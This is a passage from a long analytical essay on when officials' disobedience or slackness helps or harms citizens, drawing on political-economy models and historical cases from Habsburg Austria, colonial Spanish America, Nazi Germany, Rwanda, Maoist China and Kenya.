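A well-known law matters even if no court will enforce it today. When every soldier knows that torture is illegal, and knows that the others know, each has some reason to expect the others to refrain from it. This coordination requires some chance of later punishment. *The Administrative Foundations of Self-Enforcing Constitutions* (González de Lara, Greif and Jha, 2008) makes a related historical argument. It suggests treating constitutional rules as signs that administrators already constrain the ruler,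 rather than as devices that help citizens at large resist together. Both accounts have the advantage of not depending on mass protest.

Dragu and Polborn support the model with examples. In 2011, soldiers in Tunisia and Egypt did not use force against demonstrators and the rulers lost power, while soldiers in Bahrain and Syria did use force and the rulers kept it. Greece prosecuted members of its police and armed forces within two years of the return to democracy in 1974, whereas courts in Chile and Argentina took more than twenty years to begin convicting officials by the hundred. The prosecutions show that soldiers have reason to worry about being tried later, but they don't show that the soldiers in Tunis held back because they feared a trial.

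Rulers can also weaken officials' fear of being punished after the regime falls. Dragu and Polborn mention three ways: keeping illegal policies secret, writing vague emergency clauses into the constitution so that abuses look lawful, and appointing relatives or members of the ruler's own ethnic group, who will suffer if the regime falls whatever they do. Officials who have already committed crimes that carry the maximum punishment also have little to lose by continuing to defend the regime. Dragu and Polborn therefore suggest it might be better to punish mainly the crimes committed late in a regime's life. But officials who expect an amnesty have less reason to hold back. Punishing subordinates while the leaders who gave the orders go free seems unfair, however, and Dragu and Polborn acknowledge this conflict between deterrence and fairness.

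A more basic limitation is that officials in this model avoid what the next government is likely to punish, which may not be what harms citizens. A cruel but lawful order brings no penalty, so they carry it out with full effort. The authors note that the same logic applies to any policy that officials expect the next government to punish. An official told to distribute a landlord's fields to his tenants will hold back if he expects the landlords to return to power. Fear of later punishment therefore protects citizens only when the next government is likely to judge better than the present one.

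### What if the principal is the one who cannot be trusted?

Research on implementation generally measures officials against their principal's wishes, which makes disobedience a loss by definition. Miller and Whitford (2016) reject this premise in *Above Politics*. They look for moral hazard, the temptation to act badly when others bear the consequences, in the politicians who give the orders, whereas students of bureaucracy have mostly looked for it in officials. They consider it unrealistic to treat the delegating side as a single actor with no perverse preferences.

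In ordinary management, a superior could in principle get the best effort from his staff by paying large bonuses for good results. Miller and Whitford (2007), in *The principal's moral hazard*, show that bonuses large enough to work may cost the superior more than they are worth to him. He relies on monitoring and sanctions instead, even where this is inefficient for the organisation as a whole. Heavy supervision may therefore result as much from the superior's self-interest as from his staff's laziness.

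*Political Moral Hazard and Bureaucratic Autonomy*, a 2016 book chapter, defines political moral hazard as incentives for politicians to take actions that add up to an inefficient result. It gives the example of the Pentagon's 2005 proposal to close American military bases. Closing 33 major bases would have benefited the whole country by freeing money for more pressing defence needs, but the job losses were local, and legislators from the affected places objected fiercely. These legislators were not tyrants, and each was defending voters, but an official who faithfully gave all of them what they wanted would have served the public badly.

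Miller and Whitford's book opens with a higher-stakes confrontation. On 9 April 1987, four officials from the San Francisco office of the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated savings banks, faced five US senators who had summoned them on behalf of a constituent. The Board needed money from Congress for its deposit insurance fund, and its chairman had recently given in to a demand from the Speaker of the House in order to get a vote on the money. The four officials did not drop their case against the constituent's bank, Lincoln Savings, but the Board later took the case away from them, and Lincoln failed in 1989. *Micromanaging the administrative agencies* (Rabkin, 1990) cites research that blamed much of the wider savings-bank disaster on the industry's supporters in Congress.

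Jack Knott and Gary Miller proposed in 2008 that such agencies act partly as trustees. Newswise's *Study Helps Explain the Current Economic Crisis* illustrates the idea with parents who leave their children's inheritance with a trustee until the children are more responsible. A trustee who always did what the children asked would be useless. On this view, a regulator who resists a politician's improper request is doing his job, and greater political control of officials can harm society.

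But a trustee can be dishonest too. Miller and Whitford suggest two things that keep officials from becoming more abusive as they gain autonomy. One is a long-term bargain in which subordinates work harder in return for being left alone. The other, which they find more convincing, is professionalism, in which members of a profession hold one another to its norms. Their examples come mainly from finance, where accountants and economists have developed standards independently of any one government. A secret police force also has professional norms and long-standing bargains with its superiors, but there is little reason to expect these to restrain its abuses. Miller (2000) doubted that any set of institutions could keep the benign side of the state and fully remove its capacity for exploitation, which he attributed to logical impossibilities in social organisation rather than human frailty.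 The argument from political moral hazard removes the presumption that disobedience harms the public, but showing that disobedience helps requires separate evidence about who disobeys and why.

### The lazy, the bribable and the zealous

Most officials are neither heroes nor saboteurs. Three unpromising types show how differently slack can be distributed. The examples use the same two rulers as before, and the compliance rates are again invented.

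| Type of official | Useful orders carried out | Abusive orders carried out | Bad ruler | Decent ruler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully obedient | 100% | 100% | −40 | 65 |
| Lazy, where abuse takes more work | 70% | 50% | −4 | 51.5 |
| Lazy, where the ruler checks abusive orders most | 50% | 90% | −68 | 20.5 |
| Bribable | 70% | 50% | −34 | 44 |
| Zealot against the abuse | 90% | 10% | 60 | 82.5 |
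| Zealot for the abuse | 80% | 130% | −92 | 37 |

Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007) limit "bureaucratic slack" to laziness, defining it as an agency's tendency to pursue its mandate with too little effort and to divert resources to unproductive activities such as leisure. Whether this helps citizens depends on which orders take the most work. Hunting for people in hiding is laborious, so a lazy police force will miss many of them. But refusing a pension takes less work than paying it, so laziness can also harm citizens. The result also depends on supervision. A ruler who cares more about catching his enemies than about mending roads will check the arrests and ignore the roads, so a lazy official will save his effort on the roads. A bad ruler's priorities can therefore push lazy officials towards the worst pattern in the table, even if none of them wants to be cruel.

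The bribable official looks more promising because people will pay more to avoid larger losses, though the bribes themselves also hurt citizens. Someone facing an abusive order that would cost him 6 can outbid a factory owner who would save 2 by avoiding a safety inspection. But if each bribe costs 3, citizens under the bad ruler pay 30 to escape ten abusive orders, and the overall result is −34 instead of −4. The official also has a reason to invent threats, since he profits from them. Five extra demands, each settled for 3, would bring the total to −49, which is worse than full obedience. Only people with money get the protection, and under the decent ruler citizens lose even if the official invents nothing.

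Zealots, who care about policy for its own sake, can do citizens the most good or the most harm. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, model a legislature that wants expert officials and can reward them with discretion over policy. Only zealots respond by acquiring expertise and staying in the service, because slackers gain nothing from being allowed to decide. Over time, the officials expert enough to frustrate an order unnoticed will tend to be people with strong views about it. If they oppose an abuse, they can do more to stop it than their lazy colleagues can. If they favour it, they over-comply, which makes even a decent ruler's few abusive orders more harmful. Discretion attracts both kinds of zealot, so its value to citizens depends on which causes new officials believe in.

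## Did careless administration protect the subjects of old autocracies?

Subjects of the old European empires joked that bad administration made their governments bearable. In the Austrian version, Habsburg rule was absolutism softened by sloppiness. In the Russian version, bad enforcement cured bad laws. Both jokes assume that officials neglected harmful orders more than useful ones. The jokes are poor evidence for this, but they point to cases where we can check what the ruler ordered, what his officials did, and who gained or lost.

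### Where the jokes come from

Writers usually credit the phrase "Despotism tempered by sloppiness" to Victor Adler, the leader of the Austrian socialists, and the record supports them. The Second International's *Proceedings of the International Working-men's Congress in Paris (1889)* records his report to the socialist congress on conditions in Austria, given on 18 July. Adler told the delegates that the Austrian government was as incapable of consistent justice as of consistent oppression, and he used the phrase to describe the result. The minutes note great amusement among his listeners.

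Adler's exact words are less certain. According to the preface of the Second International proceedings, the French socialist Jules Guesde was supposed to write them up, but an election campaign delayed him for months. The version published in 1890 is a German translation of the French manuscript. Later writers often replace "despotism" with "absolutism". Adler was also adapting an old pattern, since eighteenth-century Frenchmen had called their own monarchy an absolutism tempered by songs.

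The Russian joke is harder to trace. People often attribute the version about laws being badly carried out to Prince Pyotr Vyazemsky, a poet who later supervised censorship. They usually attribute a similar joke, that the severity of Russian laws is softened because nobody has to obey them, to the satirist Mikhail Saltykov-Shchedrin, often without citing any of his works. Neither attribution is secure, and people tend to credit anonymous jokes to famous wits.

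### Police and censors in Vienna

Adler meant his line as a complaint. Austria, he said, had perhaps the most liberal laws in Europe after France and England, but a police commissioner could set aside any freedom they granted. In 1884 the government published an exceptional law against anarchists. Within a week the police had expelled more than 400 people from Vienna and neighbouring Floridsdorf, most of them innocent members or committee members of trade unions. The law stifled the young workers' movement, but the government did not keep up the pressure, and the movement recovered. By Adler's account, sloppiness helped the movement survive but did not help the people the police had already expelled.

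The same sloppiness weakened laws that the workers wanted. Austria had an eleven-hour working day and a ban on night work for women and children. Adler thought this labour law would have been the best in Europe after England's and Switzerland's if it had not existed almost entirely on paper. The authorities granted exceptions and the ministry confirmed them. There were fifteen factory inspectors, and the middle-class parties refused to pay for more, saying the army had used up the money. Adler still believed that the law had improved conditions in large factories.

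This is close to the uniform slack in the earlier arithmetic. As a party leader abroad, Adler had reason to describe his government as oppressive and his party as resilient, but he had no obvious reason to invent the improvement in the factories.

The censors could be slow too. *The Hapsburg Monarchy* (Steed, 1913) went on sale in October 1913. At the end of April 1914, a junior police official found a passage that, out of context, could be read as insulting the emperor, which was a crime. The public prosecutor banned the book from circulation in Austria and ordered the two or perhaps three unsold copies in Vienna confiscated. Steed left the passage unchanged in his second edition.

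The censorship's failure benefited Steed and anyone in Vienna who could afford an imported book and read English. Steed also suspected that "interested quarters" might have tipped off the official. If so, the book had stayed on sale for six months because nobody with influence had yet complained. People who handed out socialist newspapers were less protected. Adler told the congress that the law on hawkers allowed the authorities to bring press-offence charges against anyone who distributed a newspaper. These distributors were also easier to catch, because a constable could see a man with a bundle of papers on a street corner, while somebody had to read Steed's book to find the insult.

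A ruler's indifference can look like administrative slack to his subjects. Steed describes how Emperor Francis Joseph made arrangements with the German party in Austria in the 1870s and with the Magyar Liberals in Hungary between 1875 and 1890. He let each use the administration to oppress its opponents as long as it supplied money and recruits for the army. Croats and Romanians in Hungary therefore lived under a harsh local government even though the emperor himself was relaxed. That government was not disobeying him, since he had not asked it to treat them better.

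### Was the Russian state unwilling or unable?

In a famous case from 1872, Russian censors applied a bad law poorly. They passed a Russian translation of Karl Marx's *Capital*, reasoning that it was a difficult scholarly work which few people would read and fewer would understand. They used the discretion the law gave them, without defying anyone, and misjudged the book. The mistake directly benefited only readers who could follow a dense economic treatise, in a country where most people could not read at all.

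The rules on where Jews could live affected far more people. The state confined most Jews to the Pale of Settlement, a group of provinces in the west of the empire. Many lived outside it without a valid permit, and policemen let them stay in return for bribes. This protected families from expulsion, but they had to pay again whenever a policeman asked, and those who could not pay had to leave. It also lasted only while the policemen's superiors did not care. In 1891 the authorities expelled thousands of Jews from Moscow.

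Historians often attribute the poor execution of Russian laws to a shortage of officials. For much of the nineteenth century the empire had fewer officials per inhabitant than France or the German states, and they had to cover much greater distances. Even a willing police chief with a huge district could not enforce a decree in villages he seldom saw.

Counts of officials per head also depend on who counts as an official. Until serfdom was abolished in 1861, noble landowners punished their serfs, answered for their taxes and chose which of them went to the army, but they were not listed as state employees. An imaginary district of 20,000 people with ten state officials has one official for every 2,000 inhabitants. If ninety stewards and village elders also give orders and collect dues there, including them changes the figure to one for every 200, and leaving them out makes the peasants look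 much more lightly governed.

An administration's other work can help show whether it failed to carry out an order because it was unwilling or unable. The Russian state collected taxes and conscripted peasants year after year, so it could reach the villages when it cared enough, but it provided few schools or doctors. An administration with too few officials will assign them to what the ruler wants most. If that is money and soldiers, the orders it fails to carry out will mostly be those that would have helped its subjects.

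### The hunt for soulstealers

In 1768 a Chinese emperor pushed reluctant officials into action, which allows a comparison of the same administration before and after he intervened. *Soulstealers* (1990), by the Harvard historian Philip Kuhn, reconstructs the case from palace correspondence, edicts and interrogation notes. According to *Philip Kuhn*, Jenne's (2024) review of the book, rumours spread south of the Yangtze River that sorcerers were stealing people's vital essence, mostly by clipping the queue, the long braid that Chinese men wore. Few local officials believed the rumours. They thought peasants were ignorant and superstitious, and they reported the matter only when the panic forced them to.

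The Qianlong Emperor saw it differently, because his dynasty, the Manchu Qing, had imposed the queue on Chinese men on pain of death as a sign of submission. A man who cut off his own was declaring rebellion. The emperor was shocked that the news had taken so long to reach him, suspected that his officials were hiding things, and took over the investigation. The law already punished officials who failed to report or prosecute a crime, but it had often suited them to ignore one.

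Under the emperor's pressure, the authorities stopped looking away and arrested dozens of people, interrogated them under torture and imprisoned them. Many were wandering monks and beggars, whom settled communities already distrusted. Several died or suffered permanent injury. The New York Times' *In a Harvard Scholar's 18th-Century History, Glimpses of Modern China* (2016) adds that officials eager to prove their loyalty extracted the confessions, and that frightened people falsely accused outsiders. None of the rumours proved true, most of the key witnesses were unreliable, and the campaign petered out a few months after it began.

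The officials' early inaction was slack rather than incapacity, because the same administration produced suspects within months once the emperor insisted. It was also selective, since it spared people from an order that could only do harm. The officials held back because they thought the story was silly and did not want trouble, not because they were protecting beggars on principle. When ignoring the story became more dangerous than pursuing it, many of them tortured the people their inaction had spared.

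The order was also impossible to carry out honestly, because there were no sorcerers. An official who searched hard had no more to report than one who did not search at all. In the small model of supervision, suppose the emperor punishes 60% of officials who send him no sorcerers and 10% of those who send a confession, with a penalty of 50. An honest search doesn't help the official, because he still faces the same 60% chance of punishment. Sending a confession reduces his expected penalty from 30 to 5, a gain of 25. If the effort and distaste of torturing a confession out of a beggar amount to 30, he will refuse, but if the emperor doubles the penalty to 100, the gain rises to 50 and he will do it.

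This incentive depends on the emperor believing the confessions. If he also punishes 60% of officials whose prisoners give worthless testimony, an official gains nothing by torturing anyone. Jenne notes that the emperor questioned whether prisoners told the truth while interrogators were breaking their ankles. His doubts may help explain why the campaign ended, although officials' reluctance may also have contributed.

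Kuhn's sources probably understate how much slack there was, because he worked from correspondence between officials and the court. A magistrate who let a suspected monk go and reported nothing would be missing from those files. But a beggar threatened by a frightened crowd needed an official who would act.

### "I obey but I do not comply"

The Spanish empire gave its officials a legal way to delay royal orders. An official in the Americas who thought an order mistaken could answer it with the formula *obedezco pero no cumplo*, "I obey but I do not comply". *Autoridad y flexibilidad en la burocracia imperial española* (Phelan, 2018), the Spanish translation of a 1960 article, traces the formula to the Roman law principle that a prince cannot will an injustice. By using it, the official accepted the king's authority but took responsibility for holding the order back until the king learned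 of circumstances he might not know about.

The law allowed senior magistrates to do this when an order might cause injustice or serious social conflict. They had to justify themselves at once to the Council of the Indies, which governed the colonies from Spain on the king's behalf. The Council could then repeat or change the order. If it repeated the order, the officials could use the formula again and hope the Council would drop the matter. An exchange of letters took one to two years, so two uses could delay a decree for two to four years. An official who misjudged the Council's patience risked anything from a reprimand to prison.

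A single use of the formula was hardly slack like Roatta's excuses in Croatia, because the official openly told his superiors that he had not complied. It resembled the designed friction that Brandeis admired. But the formula became a tool of evasion when officials used it repeatedly to outlast the Council. *The King's Living Image*, a Not Even Past review of a book by the historian Alejandro Cañeque, rejects the popular idea that the phrase shows a Latin American disregard for law.

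Phelan thought the wide gap between law and practice was a necessary part of the system. He borrowed a model from the economist Andre Gunder Frank's work on Soviet industry, in which superiors set conflicting goals and subordinates choose which to meet. The Crown wanted to protect its Indigenous subjects, who were new Christians, but it also wanted the colonies to be profitable, which required Indigenous labour. An official could not satisfy both demands, so he had to guess which one his superiors really cared about, knowing they could punish him for neglecting the other.

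Phelan's main example is Mexico after the epidemic of 1576–1579, which killed a large part of the Indigenous population. The colonists still expected as much food as before, and a system of forced labour called the *repartimiento* could no longer supply enough workers even for the tasks that officials considered most urgent. Royal decrees of 1601 and 1609 called for drastic cuts in the work demanded of Indigenous people, for reasons that included compassion and the colony's dependence on their labour. The viceroys and the high court in Mexico accepted these reasons but expected the decrees to turn a threat of hunger in the cities into famine. They therefore acknowledged the Crown's authority but did not carry out the decrees.

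City dwellers, landowners and everyone else who lived on Indigenous labour gained, while Indigenous workers lost. The people who ate the grain were much closer to the viceroy than the workers who grew it. The officials may still have been right about the famine, but nobody can check because they never carried out the decrees in full.

The New Laws of 1542 are an earlier and starker case. Charles V issued them after missionaries such as Bartolomé de las Casas described what colonists were doing to Indigenous people. The laws forbade enslaving Indigenous people and set out to end the *encomienda*, a grant that entitled a colonist to tribute or labour from a group of them. When a holder died, the grant would return to the Crown instead of passing to his heirs.

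Charles sent Francisco Tello de Sandoval to enforce the laws in Mexico. The colonists protested, and Tello suspended the provisions they hated most while their envoys appealed to Spain. In Peru the viceroy, Blasco Núñez Vela, insisted on enforcing them. Gonzalo Pizarro led the colonists in a revolt, and they killed the viceroy in battle in 1546. Charles had already revoked the clause against inheriting encomiendas in 1545, though he kept the ban on slavery.

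Tello's suspension fits the theoretical case for slack. A distant ruler sent a sweeping order, and an official on the spot saw that it would cause an upheaval and held it back until the ruler reconsidered. But the order was meant to stop an abuse, and the delay protected the people committing it. A defender of Tello could answer that enforcing the law in Peru brought civil war, in which Indigenous people also suffered, and did not save the law. That is a serious argument for prudence, but the colonists still had more protection from the king than Indigenous people had from them.

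Phelan describes the rules on Indigenous labour in general as more often broken than kept. For an Indigenous villager, the Spanish administration was probably closest to the worst row of the earlier table, where officials enforce the burdens and neglect the protections. AHA's *Visions of Royal Authority in the Early Modern Spanish Empire* (2026), the programme of a conference panel, describes local agents who interpreted royal authority to fit their own agendas.

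Indigenous people did have some allies. Bishops held the official post of protector, the high courts had a special duty to defend Indigenous people at law, and missionaries could bypass a viceroy and write to Spain. But colonists could write to Spain too. Phelan notes that wealthy and educated subjects often wrote directly to the Council, and that the archive in Seville holds countless petitions from town councils and encomienda holders. Officials deciding which orders to shelve heard from both sides, but they had more reason to fear the colonists, who had killed a viceroy.

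### Lenient to whom?

Tocqueville found a similar gap in France before 1789. In *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856), he described the monarchy's administration as having rigid rules and lax practice. His most striking example is a 1757 royal declaration that threatened death for anyone who wrote or printed works against religion or the established order, at a time when Voltaire was the country's most celebrated writer. He warned that anyone who judged the government by its collected laws would make ridiculous mistakes.

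He did not regard the laxity as a safeguard. In his view it taught the French to despise the law, because they saw officials bend every rule for those who asked. The laxity also depended on rank. He observed that the government was mild, slow and considerate with people above the common level, but often harsh and always quick with the lower classes, especially peasants. In the files he read, the intendants, who governed the provinces for the king, constantly had peasants arrested over forced road work, militia service or begging. He found no intendant's order to arrest a middle-class townsman.

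If that was typical, it explains a good deal about the jokes, because the people who made them tended to be those for whom officials bent the rules. Steed opens his introduction with a list of famous men who had been witty about Austria, including Napoleon, Talleyrand, Metternich, Bismarck and Gladstone, none of whom had to fear the Viennese police. A poet whose book slipped past the censor would gladly tell his friends about it, but a peasant arrested for begging was unlikely to call the state sloppy, and nobody would have recorded his opinion if he had.

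The Spanish Crown checked its magistrates through a public judicial review at the end of their term and through secret inspections that could come at any time. The Marquis of Montesclaros, viceroy of Peru from 1607 to 1615, joked that these investigations were like gusts of wind in a town square, which only stir up dust and rubbish and make everyone cover their heads. Phelan points out that this often-quoted remark came from a man subject to investigation, and that the Council of the Indies saw the matter very differently. The investigations could end in heavy fines, confiscation or prison, although the authorities in Spain often reversed or altered the sentences.

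Adler is a partial exception, because he spoke for workers and knew what the police could do to them. His speech listed the harms of Austrian sloppiness alongside its one benefit. People who quote his line seldom mention the 400 expulsions or the fifteen factory inspectors.

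## Did less obedient administrations do less harm in the twentieth century?

To learn whether slack reduced the total harm a government did, researchers need more than jokes and court files. For the twentieth century, they have records from many places that received much the same orders, and they have compared the more obedient places with the less obedient for Germany, Rwanda, China and Kenya. Few of them observe disobedience directly. They rely on a proxy that should go with it, such as a town's administrative history or an official's hopes of promotion, and it matters whether the proxy reflects people's willingness to obey or their ability to.

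### Either side of the Prussian border

Prussia had a more professional bureaucracy than most of the states it united into Germany in 1871. In 1808 it gave its towns wide powers to govern themselves, while a Bavarian edict of the same year barred municipalities from hiring staff without approval. The economist Leander Heldring expected the difference to outlast unification. His paper *The Cost of State-Building* (2025) compares 525 municipalities within 50 kilometres of the old Prussian border. Neighbouring towns on either side should be alike in most other respects, and he found no clear differences in their Jewish populations, their Nazi vote or their medieval history of pogroms.

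The Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, ran the deportations of German Jews from 1941, but it relied on municipal officials to track where Jewish residents lived, correct the lists and arrange transport to the station. After adjusting for each municipality's Jewish population in 1939, Heldring estimated 37% more deportations on the Prussian side (45% when converted exactly from his logarithmic scale). For a municipality with average characteristics, that is about 126 people instead of 88. The less bureaucratic towns therefore deported roughly 30% fewer people.

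To test whether the Gestapo simply worked harder in Prussia, Heldring controlled for the number of Gestapo offices and for Nazi party members in local government, and the estimate barely changed. He also reconstructed 425 train transports and compared stops made by the same train, which holds the guards, route and schedule constant. He reports that trains took 74% more people from Prussian stops, after adjusting for how many Jews still lived there. This sample covers the whole country, and without Berlin the figure is close to the border estimate.

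The study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Most German Jews lived in big cities, which the border comparison mostly leaves out, so the 37% is not an estimate for the whole country. Heldring also ran a standard test for a jump in the density of municipalities at the border, and it gave a result that chance would produce about once in 200 times. He reads this as ruling out movement across the border, but such a result normally means that there is a jump. The jump may have a harmless cause, such as smaller municipalities on one side, and his direct comparison of migration figures shows no difference.

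Heldring measured how capable the administrations were, not how willing, which matters for the argument about slack because his data don't distinguish an official who lost a list from one who hid it. He found that Prussian towns divided the work among more specialised staff and were less likely to send out-of-date figures to the national statistical yearbook. An office like that can find people's addresses quickly whatever its staff think of the purpose. But willingness played some part. Bonnesoeur notes in *Agency and Administration* that historians agree almost unanimously that German municipalities took an active role in the persecution. Municipal officials also had considerable freedom in how they did so.

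Heldring's own figures also suggest that willingness mattered. Prussian municipalities were more effective than others at deporting people mainly where the Nazis had won an above-median share of the vote in 1933, and in regions whose party leaders had deported people before it was national policy. Capable officials may have held back where fewer of their neighbours supported the regime, which would be selective non-compliance. Or residents in those places may have denounced fewer people, leaving officials with less information to act on. Heldring describes the vote share as a measure of electoral oversight, but the Nazis had abolished elections by then, and voters could not punish an official who took part.

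The gap between the two sides was also widest early in the war. Towns on the Prussian side deported people sooner, and were about twice as likely to have deported most of their Jewish residents by the end. Much of the effect of slack elsewhere was therefore to delay deportations, and the number of deportations avoided does not equal the number of lives saved.

### What the same offices did for everyone else

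If efficient officials carry out whatever the government wants, they should have protected Jews better under the Weimar Republic, when the law required it. The 2025 version of Heldring's *Bureaucracy as a Tool for Politicians*, which uses 744 incidents from 1930 to 1933, finds no difference in anti-Jewish violence between Prussian and other areas. Party thugs committed most of this violence, and Heldring now holds that local government neither helped nor hindered them in any systematic way. Heldring first thought that Prussian officials had protected Jews better. Kellogg Insight's *Is an Efficient Government Always a Good Thing?* (2022) reported that formerly Prussian local governments had kept attacks on Jews to zero before 1933 and later accounted for about 6,000 additional deportations. The 2023 version of Heldring's paper still claimed that Prussian areas had seen less violence.

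There is no good evidence that efficient administration shielded German Jews while the law still protected them. The evidence that efficient administration also served good ends comes from ordinary public services.

| Formerly Prussian municipalities, compared with their neighbours | Before 1933 | Under the Nazis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anti-Jewish violence, then deportations | No clear difference | About 37% more |
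| People receiving municipal unemployment relief | More, but less precisely estimated | More, by about 0.1 standard deviations |
| Local tax raised per head | More, by about half a standard deviation | More, by about half a standard deviation |

If towns followed a bell curve, half a standard deviation would move a town from the median to about the 69th percentile, and 0.1 would move it to the 54th. The relief figures are adjusted for unemployment, so the less capable towns were reaching fewer of the people who needed help. Heldring found similar advantages for Prussian towns in school graduation rates, road building, rubbish collection and water supply, although he could find these records for only about 250 of the larger towns in Germany. Rubbish collection and water supply affect people's health, but they are at best a rough guide to how much slack harms medical care.

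Whether higher taxes bring a benefit as well as a cost depends on how the town spends the money. Under the republic, Prussian towns put their extra revenue into education. Under the Nazis, they still spent more on education, but also significantly more on police.

These results are in different units, so they can't show whether slack hindered deportations more than relief. They do show that it hindered both, so it looks more like the uniform slack in the earlier arithmetic than a safeguard aimed at abuse. Everyone in a badly run town had poorer services both before and after 1933, but only the people the regime was hunting benefited, and only during the deportations.

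### Obedient villages in Rwanda

In Rwanda the comparison concerns ordinary people's obedience. The Nyiginya kingdom spread from a small area in the centre of the country between 1700 and 1897, so some villages lived under a central state for much longer than others. In *The Origins of Violence in Rwanda*, Heldring (2021) found that villages that came under the kingdom a century earlier had about twice as much violence in 1994, when the government organised a genocide, but less violence when the government wanted peace. The kingdom had no writing or formal legal system and made its demands through chiefs and patrons backed by an army. Heldring argues that families came to regard obedience as right and taught it to their children.

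The doubling is the larger of two estimates. In the working-paper version, Heldring (2019) covered 1,449 local areas in 50 precolonial districts and measured violence by the share of the population whom village courts, called gacaca, later prosecuted for organising the killing, for murder or for attempted murder. This share averaged 8%. In a simple regression, it rises by 3 percentage points for each additional century under the state. But the kingdom may have conquered the more obedient places first, so he also estimated the effect using each district's distance from Nyanza, an early capital, and found a rise of 8 points per century. The army and officials spread outwards from Nyanza, which has little importance today, so distance from it should affect modern violence only through the date of conquest.

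The court records may exaggerate the difference. Gacaca trials depended on villagers coming forward to confess or accuse, as a new government had asked them to. If people in the older parts of the kingdom are more obedient, they probably also cooperated more with the courts, which would raise the number of prosecutions even if the violence had been the same. Heldring checked his results against a database built mainly from news and human rights reports, and most results kept the same direction, though some became less precise.

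His evidence that obedience explains the result is stronger. He asked 420 people living near an abandoned eighteenth-century border of the kingdom to follow a simple rule in an anonymous game. Following it cost them money, and nobody checked whether they did. People on the side with the longer history under the state followed the rule more. Where they were born mattered more than where they lived, which suggests they had learned the habit at home. Local government services did not differ with the age of the state, so more capable offices cannot explain the violence.

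The evidence that obedience also reduced violence is weaker. An additional century under the kingdom was associated with 37% fewer violent events between 1990 and 2000, excluding 1994. Many of those events were clashes between the army and organised rebels, and it is hard to know how much they depended on the villagers. The effect was weaker after the genocide, when about half of the population no longer lived where it had before, and the abstract of the published article mentions only the years before it.

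A better example is Rwanda's 2003 constitutional ban on violence against women, which most people would call a good law. In a 2014 survey, women in villages with a longer history under the state reported less abuse by their partners. But Heldring also found that people in those villages were less likely to speak up at community meetings, so the women may also have been less willing to tell an interviewer about abuse.

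A long history of central government doesn't always make people obedient. Heldring notes that Lowes and colleagues found that descendants of people from the former Kuba kingdom in Central Africa were less likely to follow rules that nobody enforced. He suggests that the Kuba had less need for a habit of obedience because they had courts and laws to make them comply.

In Rwanda, then, a ruler could get people to obey without officials having to force them. Estimates of the share of adult men who took part in the genocide range from 14% to 17%. When that many people will act on a broadcast or a word from a local leader, an official who stalls protects far fewer people than he would if the work had to go through him. Heldring found that the old state had a stronger effect where more households owned a radio, which fits this account.

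### Ambition in the Chinese famine

Officials who merely obeyed would do the harm that their ruler ordered, but some went further. The best-known case is China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, and the degree of over-compliance varied greatly between provinces. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) tries to explain this variation by provincial leaders' rank in the Communist Party's Central Committee. Some were full members and others were alternates, who could still hope for promotion and the much greater status that came with it.

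Kung and Chen reported that provinces under alternate members had an excess procurement ratio (their measure of how much excess grain the state took) about 3% higher than provinces under full members, and an excess death rate 1.11 per thousand higher. Taken at face value, the difference in death rates is about 33,000 additional deaths a year in a province of 30 million people. They attributed about 17% of the excess death rate to rank.

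Taking even modestly more than the quota can do so much damage because people need a minimum amount to eat. Suppose a village harvests 100 tonnes of grain and needs 75 to feed itself. A quota of 22 tonnes leaves three to spare. If an ambitious leader takes 30, the village is five tonnes short, entirely because of the eight tonnes taken above the quota.

But these estimates are no longer safe to rely on. The American Political Science Review's *Expression of Concern* (2023) warned that the article may contain errors, including wrongly compiled indicators, that "make the core findings unreliable". The journal did not require authors to deposit their data when it published the article, and Kung and Chen told the editors that the original data are unavailable, so nobody can use them to redo the calculation.

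The editors referred readers to a later study by one of the two authors. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) compares leaders ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership, who should differ in little except their status. Alternates again took more grain, and the gap was especially wide close to the line. This comparison better separates ambition from other differences between provinces. However, it is not an independent replication, and China has so few provinces that a handful of unusual leaders could change the result. It is reasonable to believe that hopes of promotion made the famine worse, but the evidence is too weak to show by how much.

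In the earlier model, an official who fears detection stops once he has done enough to be safe, but an ambitious official has to do more than his rivals. If they all reason in the same way, no quota is high enough to satisfy them. Officials who avoid effort are much less dangerous in such a system, provided they do not care about promotion.

### District officers in Kenya

The German and Rwandan studies infer obedience from history, whereas the political scientist Mai Hassan looked at officials' careers. In *Regime Threats and State Solutions* (2020), she examined how successive Kenyan presidents used officials' postings to keep control of the country. According to the Naval Postgraduate School, she used archival records of about 20,000 officer posts between 1963 and 2012 and more than 100 interviews with officials and members of the ruling elite.

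She found that local ties make an officer less useful for repression. She told MIT News that "it's hard to coerce" residents once administrators go to church and to market with them. The same ties help an officer do ordinary work, because someone who has spent years in a place knows whom to hire to build a school. Presidents who wanted officers capable of coercion kept postings short, and the districts lost some of the services that a settled officer would have provided.

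Of the four countries, Kenya comes closest to showing selective non-compliance. A Kenyan officer who stayed long enough could become better at building schools while becoming worse at coercion, whereas in Germany the efficient offices were better at both relief and deportation. This kind of slack does citizens very little harm, and Kenya's services got worse because the president tried to get rid of it.

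Posting records show where officers served and for how long, but not what they would have refused to do. Presidents also did not assign officers at random. If they left officers longest in districts that gave them no trouble, those districts would have seen little coercion whoever was in charge.

### Keeping governments in power

Obedience also affects how long a government lasts, and so how much good or harm it can do. Suppose a regime with fully obedient officials does 100 units of harm a year and stays in power for twelve years, for a total of 1,200. If its officials carry out only 60% of its orders, and this weakens it so much that it lasts only eight years, the total is 480. Slack has then prevented 60% of the harm, rather than the 40% it would have prevented if the regime had still lasted twelve years. With the same figures, a decent government would lose 60% of the good it could have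 done.

Rwanda shows that this can be hard to judge. Heldring thinks the older parts of the kingdom saw less violence during the rebel invasion of 1990 to 1993 because villagers there refused to join or shelter the rebels. Fewer clashes benefited the people who lived there. But hardliners in the government those villagers were loyal to organised the genocide in 1994, and the rebels ended it.

Disloyal officials can also endanger a democracy. After 1918 the state of Prussia, now part of the Weimar Republic, still had police chiefs who had served under the emperor. *A Cursed Inheritance* (Bondeli, 2025) uses the officers' career records to compare places where the government had replaced these chiefs and places where it had not yet done so. After a replacement, anti-democratic groups put less effort into mobilising supporters and won fewer votes.

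The government chose when to replace each chief, so the comparison would mislead if the government tended to act first where the anti-democrats were already losing ground. If the result is right, the old chiefs had probably been lenient towards the republic's enemies, so their slack was also selective and helped people who wanted to abolish elections.

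## What do rulers do about officials who do not obey?

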